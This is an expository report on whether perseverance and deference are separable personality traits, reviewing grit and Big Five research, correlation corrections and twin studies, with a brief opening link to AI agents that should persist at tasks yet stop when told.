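# Whether perseverance and obedience are separate traits in people, and what that says about AI systems

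## The traits, and what it means for them to be separable

People differ in how long they keep at a difficult task and in how readily they obey someone in authority. Suppose two engineers, Marta and Jonas, have each spent a year on a new motor, working late and rebuilding a prototype after it failed. In March their manager tells them to drop the work. Marta argues in writing for continuing, loses, and moves on to the next job. Jonas nods but keeps testing in the evenings, with parts he orders under another project's code. If perseverance and obedience vary independently, the manager couldn't have predicted either response from watching them work hard for a year. She could have guessed if hard workers were generally obedient, or generally defiant. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem, because they want an agent that works at a hard task for hours and also stops when a person tells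 it to.

### The Big Five and their facets

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, on which people differ. *Personality Traits*, a chapter in Noba's online psychology textbook, gives the example that someone who scores high on extraversion should be sociable in different situations and over time. Most personality researchers sort traits with the Big Five, or five-factor model, which grew out of studies of the adjectives people use to describe one another. Its broad traits are openness (curiosity about ideas, art and new experience), conscientiousness (being hard-working, orderly, dependable and self-disciplined), extraversion (being sociable, lively and assertive), agreeableness (being kind, trusting, polite and averse to conflict) and neuroticism (being easily upset or worried). Everyone falls somewhere on all five, so the model does not sort people into types.

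The Revised NEO Personality Inventory, a widely used questionnaire for the Big Five, divides each broad trait into six narrower ones, called facets. Respondents rate 240 statements on a five-point scale, eight for each facet. Costa, McCrae and Dye (1991), in *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*, settled the items with answers from 1,539 adults and then compared the new scales with other questionnaires in a second sample of 394. The facets of the two traits that matter here are these:

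| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|
| Competence: belief in one's own ability to get things done | Trust: belief that others mean well |
| Order: keeping things and tasks organised | Straightforwardness: frankness with others |
| Dutifulness: meeting obligations and keeping to principles | Altruism: active concern for others' welfare |
| Achievement striving: ambition and hard work towards goals | Compliance: giving way in a conflict instead of fighting back |
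| Self-discipline: starting a task and finishing it despite boredom | Modesty: playing down one's achievements |
| Deliberation: thinking before acting | Tender-mindedness: sympathy for others |

The name of the compliance facet is misleading here, because the facet describes how someone behaves in a quarrel with anyone, whether a neighbour, a colleague or a boss.

Costa and his co-authors saw two sides to conscientiousness, a proactive one (the need to achieve, commitment to work) and an inhibitive one (scruple and caution). DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007), in *Between Facets and Domains*, found a similar division in all five traits. They ran a factor analysis on two long questionnaires completed by 481 adults. This technique finds groups of scales on which the same people tend to score high or low together. Conscientiousness split into industriousness and orderliness, and agreeableness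 into compassion and politeness. They call these halves aspects. A facet's loading, usually between 0 and 1, measures how closely it goes with an aspect. Compliance loaded 0.71 on politeness and 0.35 on compassion. Achievement striving went with industriousness (0.65, against 0.42 for orderliness). Dutifulness did too, though less clearly (0.63 against 0.50), which counts against grouping duty with rule-keeping and ambition with effort. In these answers, people who reported meeting their obligations also tended to report getting their work done.

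### Grit

In *Grit* (2007), Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues proposed a trait that they thought the older lists had missed. They defined grit as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and divided it into perseverance of effort and consistency of interest over years. Respondents to Duckworth's *12-Item Grit Scale* (2021) choose among five answers to each statement, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The perseverance statements include "Setbacks don't discourage me" and "I have overcome setbacks to conquer an important challenge". The consistency statements include "My interests change from year to year" and "New ideas and projects sometimes distract me from previous ones". The scorer reverses the answers to the consistency statements, so agreeing with them lowers the total.

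All four statements concern only the respondent and a goal. A person could agree that setbacks never discourage her while thinking of a project she dropped on request to pursue the same ambition another way. A goal held for years is separate from any single project that serves it, so Marta may care about quiet motors for the rest of her career and still file the drawings.

Timescale also sets grit apart from related traits. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton contrasted resistance to "hourly temptations" with the zeal and capacity for hard labour that he saw in high achievers. Duckworth and Gross (2014) match the first to self-control and the second to grit. Early twentieth-century researchers tried to measure persistence in minutes or seconds, by having people hold out an arm or work at anagrams that had no solution. The Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit* raises the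 question of whether that is the same trait as keeping to an aim for years. Conscientiousness is harder to tell apart from grit, since Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much ado about grit*, found a very strong correlation between the two.

### Obedience and the things that resemble it

Obedience is the behaviour of doing what an authority orders. The same act can come from fear of dismissal, agreement with the order, indifference or a settled habit of accepting what superiors decide. Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, recorded behaviour on a single occasion and did not establish the disposition behind it.

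Deference here means that settled habit, the general tendency to accept the decisions of those in authority. Conformity doesn't require an authority. A new employee who starts eating lunch at her desk because everyone else does is conforming, though nobody has ordered her to. Politeness concerns manner and consideration, so a person can refuse an order politely or carry it out rudely.

There is no trait of obedience or deference among the Big Five or their thirty facets. The questionnaire that DeYoung and colleagues built to measure their ten aspects of the Big Five spreads related items across several aspects. "Respect authority" counts towards politeness, "See that rules are observed" towards orderliness and "Finish what I start" towards industriousness. "Respect authority" is one of ten politeness items and among the weakest. In a sample of 480 students, its loading was 0.33, compared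 with 0.69 for "Take advantage of others", which is scored in reverse. A high politeness score is therefore mainly evidence that someone avoids insulting, exploiting and fighting people, and only weak evidence that they accept orders.

Researchers classify respect for rules and authority differently. The framework of ACT, the American testing organisation, lists persistence and rule consciousness as separate components. It defines persistence as working hard and keeping focus despite setbacks, and rule consciousness as following rules and procedures and complying with authority. It groups both with dependability and order, which are standard parts of conscientiousness, whereas DeYoung and colleagues place respect for authority under agreeableness. DeYoung and colleagues also argue, from their own earlier work, that conformity with moral norms doesn't fit within any one of the Big Five traits.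 They describe it as a combination of high emotional stability, conscientiousness and agreeableness with low extraversion and openness.

A researcher who measures deference with items about rules and duty is likely to find it closer to perseverance than one who measures it with items about avoiding quarrels, even if both study the same people. Judge, Rodell and colleagues (2013) arranged personality traits in three levels, with two aspects under each broad trait and six facets under those, to test which level best predicts performance at work. The broad level is the least useful for distinguishing perseverance from deference, because a single conscientiousness score combines finishing what one starts with seeing that rules are observed.

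### Correlation, and what measurement error does to it

A correlation, written r, measures how closely people's standing on one trait tracks their standing on another. It runs from −1 (the highest on one are the lowest on the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (people rank the same on both, with proportional gaps between them). The square of r is the share of the variance in one trait that the other accounts for. Duckworth and colleagues found that grit accounted for an average of 4% of the variance in measures of success, a correlation of about 0.2.

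Questionnaires blur correlations. A score is the person's true standing plus some error, from a misread item or a bad morning. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true standing. Researchers estimate it from how well the items of a scale agree with one another, or by asking people twice: when 90 of DeYoung and colleagues' students answered again after about 38 days, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 on average. Random error widens the spread of scores on each trait but adds nothing to what the two traits share. Since a correlation is the shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads, error makes it smaller. To undo the shrinkage, one divides by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

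corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first scale × reliability of the second)

Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, reports correlations between the thirty NEO facet scales and the free substitutes that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg wrote for them. Each pair of scales was meant to measure the same thing and should correlate at close to 1, but the average was 0.73. Measurement error lowers observed correlations, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities corrects for it. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.73/√0.60, or about 0.94. The effect is larger for short scales. Johnson's own four-item scale for dutifulness has a reliability of 0.69, and two scales with that reliability would turn a true correlation of 0.50 into an observed 0.35.

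The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, but in questionnaires they often are related. Someone who tends to agree with any statement, or who likes to look good, scores higher on both, which makes the observed correlation too high. Many people see both perseverance and respect for authority as virtues, so this is a real risk here. One defence is to word some items in reverse, as Duckworth and colleagues did and as DeYoung and colleagues required of every scale. Johnson did not require it for his short form, where he gave priority to how well the items agreed with one another.

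Neither version of the number says much until one translates it into people. Suppose two traits both follow the normal bell curve and correlate at r. Take someone above the median on one of them, that is, in the upper half of the population. The probability that this person is also in the upper half on the other trait is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula has a geometric reason. One can draw the population as a round cloud of points and the two traits as arrows from its centre, set at an angle whose cosine is r. A person is above the median on a trait if their point lies on the side towards which that arrow points. The people above the median on both fill a wedge of the cloud with an angle of π − arccos(r), while those above it on the first trait fill a half circle, with an angle of π. The probability is the ratio of the two angles, and it simplifies to the expression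 above.

If two traits are uncorrelated, a person in the upper half of one has a 50% chance of being in the upper half of the other. That chance is 56% at a correlation of 0.2, 67% at 0.5, and 82% at 0.84. So at 0.5, which psychologists would ordinarily call a large correlation, one in three people in the upper half of one trait are in the lower half of the other. Even at 0.94, the correlation for Goldberg's matched scales, about one in nine would be in the lower half of the other.

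In this report, two traits are separable when they correlate so weakly that knowing how someone ranks on one does little to predict how they rank on the other. There is no natural cut-off. Traits that correlate at 0.2 are clearly separable and traits that correlate at 0.84 clearly are not, but around 0.5 the answer depends on the purpose. At 0.5, someone above average on one trait has roughly two-to-one odds of being above average on the other, and a manager choosing one engineer for a sensitive project would be unwise to rely on those odds. Two traits can also share causes and still be separable, because a particular person can be high in one and low in the other. According to the University of Pennsylvania page on Duckworth's research, gritty people are on average more self-controlled, but some extremely gritty people lack self-control and some very self-controlled people are not especially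 gritty.

### Persistence and deference crossed

If persistence and deference are separable, all four combinations of high and low should be common. Two more engineers, Tomas and Ruth, had motor projects of their own and received the same order in March.

| | High deference | Low deference |
|---|---|---|
| **High persistence** | Marta argues her case, loses and stops. | Jonas carries on in the evenings. |
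| **Low persistence** | Tomas lost interest in January and is relieved to stop. | Ruth gave up in February, and ignores the manager's request for her notes. |

If a population is split at the median of each trait, the arcsine formula gives the size of each cell. With no correlation, each cell holds 25 people in every 100. If persistence and deference correlate at 0.2, Marta's and Ruth's cells hold 28 each, and Jonas's and Tomas's hold 22 each. At 0.5, the first two hold 33 each and the other two 17. At 0.84, Jonas's cell would hold only 9. If the correlation were negative, his cell would be larger than Marta's.

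Marta shows constructive persistence, which means continuing to work or argue for an aim by permitted means, and accepting the decision when overruled. She can accept the decision without changing her mind, and she would still be showing constructive persistence if she came back in the autumn with new test data and asked the manager to reconsider. Jonas shows defiant persistence, which means carrying on after a legitimate authority has said to stop. He would be just as defiant if, instead of hiding it, he told the manager to her face that he meant to continue. If the order had come from a salesman with no say over engineering, Jonas could have ignored it without being defiant in this sense, because the salesman would not have been a legitimate authority.

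Both terms describe conduct, while the cells describe tendencies, so they match only loosely. A deferential engineer may once defy an order because she believes the motor will catch fire without another test, and an undeferential engineer may stop when told to because he needs the job.

Tomas shows the problem with measuring deference by counting who stops. He obeyed, but he wasn't going to continue anyway, so he would have stopped even if he had been as stubborn as Ruth. An order to stop tests deference only in people who would otherwise have continued. A study that records only who stops will therefore find more disobedience among persistent people even if they are as deferential as everyone else, and persistence and deference will look opposed when they may be unrelated.

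## Questionnaire studies of whether grit differs from conscientiousness

If grit is only a newer name for conscientiousness, decades of research on conscientious people, including how they respond to authority, already apply to gritty people. In an article she co-wrote for the Association for Psychological Science, Duckworth places grit in the conscientiousness family, closest to achievement motivation. She distinguishes it from a general tendency to be reliable, self-controlled, orderly and industrious, on the grounds that grit is about long-term stamina rather than short-term intensity. For example, an accountant who files every return on time is dependable, but may never have pursued a goal for more than a year.

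### The first studies

In *Grit*, Duckworth and colleagues studied six groups: two samples of adults (1,545 and 690 people), 138 Ivy League undergraduates, two classes of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (1,218 and 1,308), and 175 competitors in the National Spelling Bee. Grit correlated highly with conscientiousness. Even so, it helped to predict education, grades, staying at the academy and rank in the spelling contest after the researchers allowed for conscientiousness and IQ. The effects were small. Grit explained an average of 4% of the variance in these outcomes, and *Beyond Passion and Perseverance*, a 2021 review, gives a range of about 1.4% to 6.3%, which corresponds to correlations of 0.12 to 0.25.

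The West Point result became the best known, but a statistical mistake made it look much larger than it was. In 2009 Duckworth and her colleague Patrick Quinn, who had shortened the grit scale to eight items, wrote that cadets one standard deviation above average in grit were 99% more likely to complete the summer training. They had misread an odds ratio of 1.99. The odds of finishing are the number who finish divided by the number who drop out. According to *Much ado about grit*, about 94% of cadets finished, so the odds were 94 to 6, or 15.7. Multiplying by 1.99 gives odds of 31.2, which means 96.9% finish. The increase is about 3%, the same figure Iowa State University gives in its account of the reanalysis by Marcus Credé, who works there. But the share who drop out falls from 6% to about 3%, so an academy worried about losing cadets could still reasonably care about grit.

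Duckworth kept working with West Point and collected data on 11,258 cadets from nine entering classes, as Penn Almanac's *Predicting Success* reported in 2019. She compared their grit scores with their entrance exam and fitness test results. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit*, a 2020 paper, reports that grit predicted completion of the training better than either cognitive or physical ability.

Comparing grit with ability among cadets favours grit, because the academy has already selected them on exam results, so they differ less in ability than the general population. Suppose ability correlates with performance at 0.5 in the general population, roughly the figure that Credé and colleagues cite from earlier research. In a selected group whose ability scores spread only half as widely, the correlation drops to about 0.28, and ability explains 8% of the variance in performance instead of 25%.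 The academy does not select on grit scores, so selection weakens grit's correlation with performance less.

Zissman and Ganzach (2020, *In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect*) avoided this by using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which follows a representative sample of young Americans. For each trait, they calculated how much extra variance in success it explained once the other predictors were in the model. Intelligence explained 48 to 90 times as much extra variance as grit in educational success, and 13 times as much in job-market success. Conscientiousness explained about twice as much as grit, so grit did not improve on the older trait in this sample. But both contributions were tiny beside that of intelligence, and a ratio of two such small numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

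In *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*, Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt found that grittier employees in a representative German sample had higher incomes, more prestigious jobs and more job satisfaction, after controlling for cognitive ability and social background. These controls did not include conscientiousness, so the result shows that persistence matters at work but does not show whether grit is anything more than the industrious side of conscientiousness.

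### The 2017 meta-analysis

Credé, Tynan and Harms's meta-analysis *Much ado about grit* pooled 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples, covering 66,807 people. After correction for measurement error, overall grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.84. Grit's correlation with performance was about 0.18. Two earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between conscientiousness and academic performance at 0.21 and 0.23, so grit did not predict performance any better than conscientiousness did.

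The pooled data also failed to support the idea that perseverance of effort and consistency of interest are two parts of a single trait. Duckworth and Quinn had claimed support for it because a model with overall grit above the two parts fitted the answers better than a model with no parts. Credé and colleagues object that this comparison cannot settle the matter. The loadings, which measure how strongly each part reflects overall grit, have to be estimated from a single number, the correlation between the parts. If that correlation is 0.6, any two loadings that multiply to 0.6 reproduce the data, such as 0.75 and 0.8, or 1.0 and 0.6. Forcing the loadings to be equal makes both about 0.77, but the model then fits exactly as well as one with two correlated traits and nothing above them.

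A better test is how strongly perseverance and consistency correlate, because a high correlation would make a single trait plausible. Some studies have found a correlation close to zero and others a very strong one. The wording of the scale may explain some of the disagreement. Only the consistency items are reverse-scored, so someone who tends to agree with any statement scores high on perseverance and low on consistency, which lowers the correlation.

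Perseverance also had clearly higher correlations with success than consistency did. Hagen and Solem (2020) quote the meta-analytic figures for perseverance as 0.22 with high-school grades and 0.20 with undergraduate grades. Once Credé and colleagues controlled for conscientiousness, overall grit explained essentially no further variance in academic performance, while perseverance alone still explained some. *Beyond standardized measures*, a 2026 study of German school students, still presents the evidence this way. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* describes two later longitudinal studies, outside the meta-analysis, in which perseverance predicted achievement after researchers controlled for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control. One study followed Finnish pupils in grades 6 to 9, and the other followed Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 6.

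This result may have a simpler explanation than perseverance containing something that conscientiousness lacks. A broad conscientiousness score averages hard work with tidiness and reliability. If grades depend mainly on hard work, that average predicts them less well than hard work alone would, so adding a separate measure of hard work will improve the prediction even though it measures nothing new. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to control for the industrious facet by itself instead of the whole trait.

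### Similar items and what they show

Credé told Iowa State University that many of the questions on grit scales are "almost word-for-word the same" as those on conscientiousness scales. The short grit scale includes "I finish whatever I begin", and the industriousness scale of DeYoung and colleagues includes "Finish what I start". A respondent who agrees with one will almost certainly agree with the other, whether or not grit is a distinct trait. Two scales built from such pairs will therefore have a correlation close to 1 after correction for measurement error.

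The jangle fallacy is the assumption that two measures with different names must measure different things. One check for it, described by Hagen and Solem, is whether grit explains part of an outcome that conscientiousness does not. Another is to analyse the answers item by item. Ponnock, Muenks and colleagues (2020) did this with adolescents in *Grit and conscientiousness*, because most earlier studies had only correlated the total scores. They pooled the items from both questionnaires in one factor analysis, so that the grit items could form a separate group if they measured something different. The two sets of items overlapped almost completely, according to the University of Maryland, where most of the team worked.

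This is strong evidence that the existing scales measure one thing, but weaker evidence about the trait Duckworth described, which she defined by its duration. The Maryland team noticed that her items do not make clear what "long-term" means. A student thinking of last week's essay and a student thinking of ten years of violin practice can both agree that they finish whatever they begin. If most items on a questionnaire leave the period open, its scores can't cleanly separate people who keep an aim for years from people who finish things promptly, and it may miss a real difference.

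The team then wrote a new grit measure that defines long-term as six months, which they thought suitable for older adolescents. Scores on it varied less with age and culture than scores on Duckworth's scale. But six months is still short compared with the aims Duckworth had in mind, and respondents reporting on six months of effort may be describing the same habits as before. Duckworth's own revision, the eight-item scale, has only one item that names a period. That item is about difficulty keeping focus on projects that take more than a few months. It belongs to the consistency half, so the perseverance items give no period and the revision answers only part of the objection about duration.

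In a 2017 study of high-school and college students, Muenks, Wigfield and colleagues compared grit with a wider set of related traits, including self-control, conscientiousness and effort regulation, the habit of keeping up one's work when a course is dull or hard. Perseverance predicted students' later grades and consistency did not, but several of the related measures predicted them better than grit did. Researchers in education and in personality had each named the tendency to keep working before Duckworth did, and their questionnaires resemble hers, so grit overlaps with other measures besides conscientiousness.

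### Evidence from twins

Twin studies examine whether perseverance and conscientiousness overlap because they share causes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more on a trait than fraternal twins do, researchers usually infer that genetic differences contribute to it. The same logic applies across two traits. If one twin's perseverance predicts the other twin's conscientiousness better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones, some of the same genetic differences affect both. The genetic correlation measures how much these genetic influences overlap, and a value of 1 means they are the same.

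For *True Grit and Genetics* (2016), Rimfeld, Kovas and colleagues gave the short grit scale and a Big Five questionnaire to 2,321 pairs of British twins aged 16. They attributed 37% of the variation in perseverance and 20% of the variation in consistency to genetic differences, and found no sign that growing up in the same home made twins alike on either. The twins' scores for perseverance and conscientiousness correlated at 0.53, but the genetic influences on the two traits correlated at 0.86. Personality, mainly conscientiousness, explained about 6% of the variation in national exam results, and grit added little to that.

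Measurement error in short scales could explain most of the gap between the 0.53 correlation and the meta-analysis's 0.84. If both scales had a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.82 would come out as 0.53. The genetic correlation compares one twin's answers with the other's, so one person's careless reading can't inflate it, but an inherited habit of describing oneself favourably could. Two traits can also share most of their genetic influences but respond differently to experience, so two people with similar genes could end up equally hard-working but not equally reliable. Rimfeld and colleagues conclude that perseverance and conscientiousness are largely the same trait. Their two correlations support this for conscientiousness as a whole, but don't show whether perseverance is equally close to each of its parts.

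Tucker-Drob, Engelhardt and colleagues (2016) measured grit in 811 school-aged twins and triplets in Texas, alongside six other traits that schools try to encourage, such as intellectual curiosity and the belief that one can become more intelligent. One highly heritable factor accounted for much of what the seven measures shared. Grit therefore overlaps with students' attitudes to learning as well as with conscientiousness, at least in children's and teenagers' self-reports.

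### The part of conscientiousness that grit resembles

A correlation of 0.84 with conscientiousness is compatible with a much weaker one with duty. Suppose that conscientiousness has three facets, productiveness, organisation and responsibility, which correlate with one another at 0.6. Suppose too that perseverance correlates at 0.95 with productiveness and at only 0.6 with each of the others. The correlation between perseverance and the sum of the three is

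(0.95 + 0.6 + 0.6) / √(3 + 6 × 0.6) = 2.15 / 2.57 ≈ 0.84

The numerator is the sum of perseverance's covariances with each facet, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the summed score. Perseverance correlates at 0.84 with the total, but about three in ten people in the upper half on perseverance would be in the lower half on responsibility. These invented figures show how a study can report that perseverance is nearly identical to conscientiousness when it is nearly identical to only one facet.

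Schmidt, Nagy and colleagues (2018), in *Same same, but different*, compared both parts of grit with the facets of conscientiousness. Perseverance, and to a lesser degree grit as a whole, was related to the proactive side of conscientiousness and much less to the inhibitive side (order and self-control). The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers as saying that their findings would fit calling grit "just proactive Conscientiousness or industriousness". This is close to Duckworth's remark that grit overlaps most with achievement motivation. The two sides disagree mainly over whether long-term stamina deserves a separate name.

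Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle*, repeated the comparison using the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire whose conscientiousness scale has the three facets in the example above. Productiveness means working efficiently and staying with a task until it is done, and responsibility means being steady and reliable. Perseverance was essentially interchangeable with productiveness, but not with organisation or responsibility. Consistency of interest was distinct from all three facets and from perseverance. What grit adds to conscientiousness is therefore mostly consistency of interest, which predicts success less well than perseverance does.

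The same study gives Duckworth some support. Compared with the facets of conscientiousness, grit's two parts tended to correlate more strongly with outcomes that take years to build up, such as income, education and accumulated knowledge. But no facet from either questionnaire was the best predictor overall. The study also cautions that education may raise grit, as well as grit raising education. The results allow for a small effect of long-term commitment, but confirming it would require following the same people for years.

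For the question of obedience, the distinction between productiveness and responsibility matters more than whether grit differs from conscientiousness. People who score high on perseverance very probably work hard and finish tasks, but the score is a much less certain guide to whether they keep their obligations, and none of its items mention a superior. Productiveness and responsibility are not sharply separate, since dutifulness was more closely related to industriousness than to orderliness in the data of DeYoung and colleagues. A fair comparison with deference therefore uses a score for perseverance, productiveness or achievement striving, and measures duty separately. With a total score for conscientiousness, perseverance could seem related to deference only because reliable people tend to accept decisions from above.

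## Questionnaire studies of perseverance and deference in the same people

To find out whether persistent people also tend to be deferential, researchers have to give the same people a scale for each. For perseverance, a scale of industriousness, productiveness or the perseverance half of grit works equally well. Deference has no Big Five scale of its own, so researchers use scales that partly measure it, such as politeness, dutifulness or attitudes to political authority.

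Most of the useful figures come from three studies. DeYoung and colleagues calculated the correlations among all ten of their aspects in the 481 adults from an Oregon community panel and in the 480 Canadian students. In *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity* (2002), DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins gave Big Five questionnaires to 245 students and 222 other people recruited around the University of Toronto, along with two scales on which respondents admit or deny moral lapses such as lying and littering. In *A meta-analytic investigation of conscientiousness in the prediction of job performance* (2006), Dudley, Orvis and colleagues pooled studies of workers who had completed scales for the narrower parts of conscientiousness.

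| First scale | Second scale | Correlation | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industriousness | Politeness | 0.18; 0.16 | 481 adults; 480 students | DeYoung and colleagues, 2007 |
| Industriousness | Low assertiveness | −0.39; −0.34 | The same two groups | DeYoung and colleagues, 2007 |
| Industriousness | Orderliness | 0.39; 0.38 | The same two groups | DeYoung and colleagues, 2007 |
| Achievement striving | Denying moral lapses | 0.19 | 245 students | DeYoung and colleagues, 2002 |
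| Dutifulness | Denying moral lapses | 0.42 | 245 students | DeYoung and colleagues, 2002 |
| Achievement, dependability, order and caution | One another | 0.14 to 0.60 | Workers, many samples | Dudley and colleagues |

### Industriousness, politeness and taking charge

Industriousness and politeness are separable. Correcting for measurement error raises their correlation only to 0.23 in the adults and 0.21 in the students. At 0.23, among 50 people who are above the median in industriousness, about 29 would also be above the median in politeness and 21 would be below it. Industriousness is much more closely related to some other traits. Its correlation with withdrawal, the aspect of neuroticism that covers worry, sadness and discouragement, is −0.46 in the adults and −0.49 in the students.

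The way DeYoung and colleagues selected statements for the scales made little difference to this correlation, though it could have made it too low. They dropped any statement whose correlation with a second aspect came within 0.10 of its correlation with the intended one, which removed statements that polite and industrious people were equally likely to endorse. But before selecting any statements, they had also calculated scores for each aspect from the 75 original facet scales. The correlation between industriousness and politeness in those scores was 0.25, close to the corrected figure of 0.23.

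A more serious worry is that the politeness scale has little to do with authority. Some of what we would ordinarily call deference is instead covered by the assertiveness scale, which belongs to extraversion. Agreeing with its items "Wait for others to lead the way" or "Hold back my opinions" lowers the assertiveness score, so a low score partly reflects following other people's lead. Industrious people are less inclined to follow in this way, and industriousness correlates about twice as strongly with assertiveness as with politeness.

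Assertive people also tend to be less polite, with correlations of −0.29 in the adults and −0.15 in the students, and this hides part of the link between industriousness and politeness. To see how much, one can calculate the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains among people who are equally assertive. For the adults it is

(0.18 + 0.39 × 0.29) / √((1 − 0.39²)(1 − 0.29²)) ≈ 0.33

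and for the students it is about 0.23. So if two people are equally inclined to take charge, the harder worker is somewhat more likely to be the polite one. In the whole population the effect is weaker, because hard workers are also more likely to be the sort of people who take charge, and such people are on average less polite. Marta, who argues her case in writing and then stops, would probably score high on all three traits. The combination isn't rare, but nobody could predict it from her industriousness alone.

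Rule-keeping, which counts towards orderliness, is closer to industriousness. Orderliness and industriousness correlate at nearly 0.4, or about 0.5 after correction for measurement error. However, most of the orderliness statements concern tidiness, schedules and wanting details to be right, so the correlation may reflect those traits more than rule-keeping.

### Duty and ambition within conscientiousness

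Duty should be the deference-type trait hardest to separate from perseverance, since both belong to conscientiousness. Dudley and colleagues sorted the narrower conscientiousness scales into achievement, dependability, order and cautiousness, of which dependability is closest to dutifulness. The correlations among the four ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 and varied a good deal between studies.

Part of that variation comes from the questionnaires. Scales from different questionnaires correlated at only 0.52 on average when they were meant to measure the same narrow trait, and at 0.30 when they were meant to measure different ones. The first figure can serve as a rough estimate of reliability, since it shows how well a scale tracks its trait when someone else writes the questions. Dividing the unrounded figures (0.295 by 0.524) gives a correlation of about 0.56 between two narrow traits measured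 without error. At that correlation, roughly 69% of people in the upper half of one trait are also in the upper half of the other, so the traits are related but far from interchangeable. The 0.56 is an average over six pairs of traits, and the correlation between achievement and dependability could be higher or lower. The method probably also overcorrects, because two questionnaires can define "achievement" slightly differently.

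In the same analysis, dependability influenced total conscientiousness scores more than achievement, order or cautiousness did, so a study that uses the total gives more weight to the dutiful side of the trait. The four facets together left 35% of the variance in total scores unexplained. *Two facets of conscientiousness and the knowledge sharing dilemmas in the workplace* (Chae, Park and Choi, 2019) also found that achievement striving and dutifulness can go with opposite behaviour when it comes to employees sharing what they know.

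### The case for a common factor

Some psychologists think that something more general underlies all these distinctions. Digman (1997), in *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five*, analysed the correlations among the Big Five in 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults. In every study, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) formed one group, and extraversion and intellect formed another. He suggested that the first group reflects socialisation, meaning how well someone has absorbed the demands of living with others. DeYoung and his co-authors call the first group Stability and the second Plasticity. If Stability is a real disposition, it contributes to both industriousness and accommodation, and we would expect the two to tend to occur in the same people.

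van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), in *The General Factor of Personality*, found both groups again in a meta-analysis of 212 samples with 144,117 people, and above them a single general factor on which the desirable end of every trait scores high. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), a book chapter on this general factor, compared 21 sets of data. It rejects a model with five uncorrelated traits because the model fitted "catastrophically badly", with values of about 0 on two indices of fit.

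Those zeros can't show how strongly the traits are related, which is what matters for whether they are separate. The indices measure how much better a model fits than a baseline in which none of the scores correlate. A model with five uncorrelated scores is that baseline, so it gets 0 whether the true correlations are 0.1 or 0.7.

A higher-order factor also adds nothing to the correlation between the traits, because it only describes correlations that are already there. In the students' answers to the NEO inventory, conscientiousness had a loading of 0.59 on Stability and agreeableness 0.34. The product of these loadings is 0.20, which is the correlation between the two traits that went into the analysis. With a correlation of that size, four in ten conscientious people could still be below average in agreeableness.

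The correlation itself depends heavily on the questionnaire:

| Questionnaire | Agreeableness with conscientiousness, students | The same, community adults |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues' ten-aspect scales | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Revised NEO Personality Inventory | 0.20 | no figure |
| Big Five Inventory, a short questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Ratings of oneself on single adjectives | 0.47 | 0.36 |

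The same students answered both the ten-aspect scales and the Big Five Inventory, so differences between groups of people can't explain the gap between 0.22 and 0.38. The general factor is just as unstable. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* reports that, by one method of calculation, the general factor accounts for between 7% and 67% of the variance in a total personality score, depending on which of the 21 datasets is used.

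### Does the common factor predict conformity?

The most direct evidence against the two traits being independent is a 2002 study by DeYoung and colleagues. They predicted that people high in Stability would conform more and people high in Plasticity would conform less. Both predictions held when they tested them with a structural equation model, which estimates the relations among underlying traits from several imperfect scales at once. The standardised coefficient from Stability to conformity was 0.98 in the students and 0.69 in the community sample, and the coefficients from Plasticity were −0.48 and −0.42.

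The coefficient of 0.98 is the effect of Stability on conformity with Plasticity held constant. Because the two factors were correlated at about 0.5, it doesn't show that Stability and conformity are nearly identical. Their simple correlation, calculated from the published coefficients, is about 0.76 in the students and 0.47 in the community sample. That is still substantial, particularly among the students, so the result can't be dismissed on statistical grounds.

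The problem is how the study measured conformity. Nobody in it received an order or faced a group that disagreed with them. Instead, they filled in the Impression Management scale and the Lie scale, which ask people whether they lie, gossip, cheat or drop litter. Someone who denies all this may well be upright, but uprightness can lead a person to refuse an order as easily as to follow one. Jonas could truthfully report that he never litters or gossips, and he might still keep going to the workshop every evening after his manager told him to stop.

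Ambition and duty also differ at the level of single facets. Impression Management correlated at 0.42 with dutifulness but only 0.19 with achievement striving, and the Lie scale correlated with them at 0.41 and 0.23. Impression Management correlated most strongly with straightforwardness (0.54), which makes sense for a scale about honesty. Its correlation with compliance was 0.30, and with assertiveness it was 0. So even if one accepts these scales as a measure of conformity, achievement striving, the perseverance-type facet, is related to it about as weakly as industriousness is to politeness.

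### How much of the common factor is halo

Halo, the tendency to rate oneself well or badly on everything, can make unrelated traits appear correlated. Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness are unrelated, but a fifth of the variance in each score comes from how favourably respondents see themselves. The two scores will then correlate at 0.20, as they do in the NEO inventory. This objection applies especially to the conformity study, because psychologists originally designed both of its conformity scales to detect people who exaggerate their virtues. If Stability partly measures self-flattery, it should predict scores on those scales.

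DeYoung and his co-authors anticipated the objection that such scales mainly measure exaggeration. They cite earlier research showing that controlling for the scales usually makes self-ratings agree less with observers' ratings, whereas removing exaggeration should make them agree more. They also cite experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which high scorers were particularly responsive to what people around them expected. They conclude that most of the variation in these scores reflects real differences in conduct, with some overstatement added.

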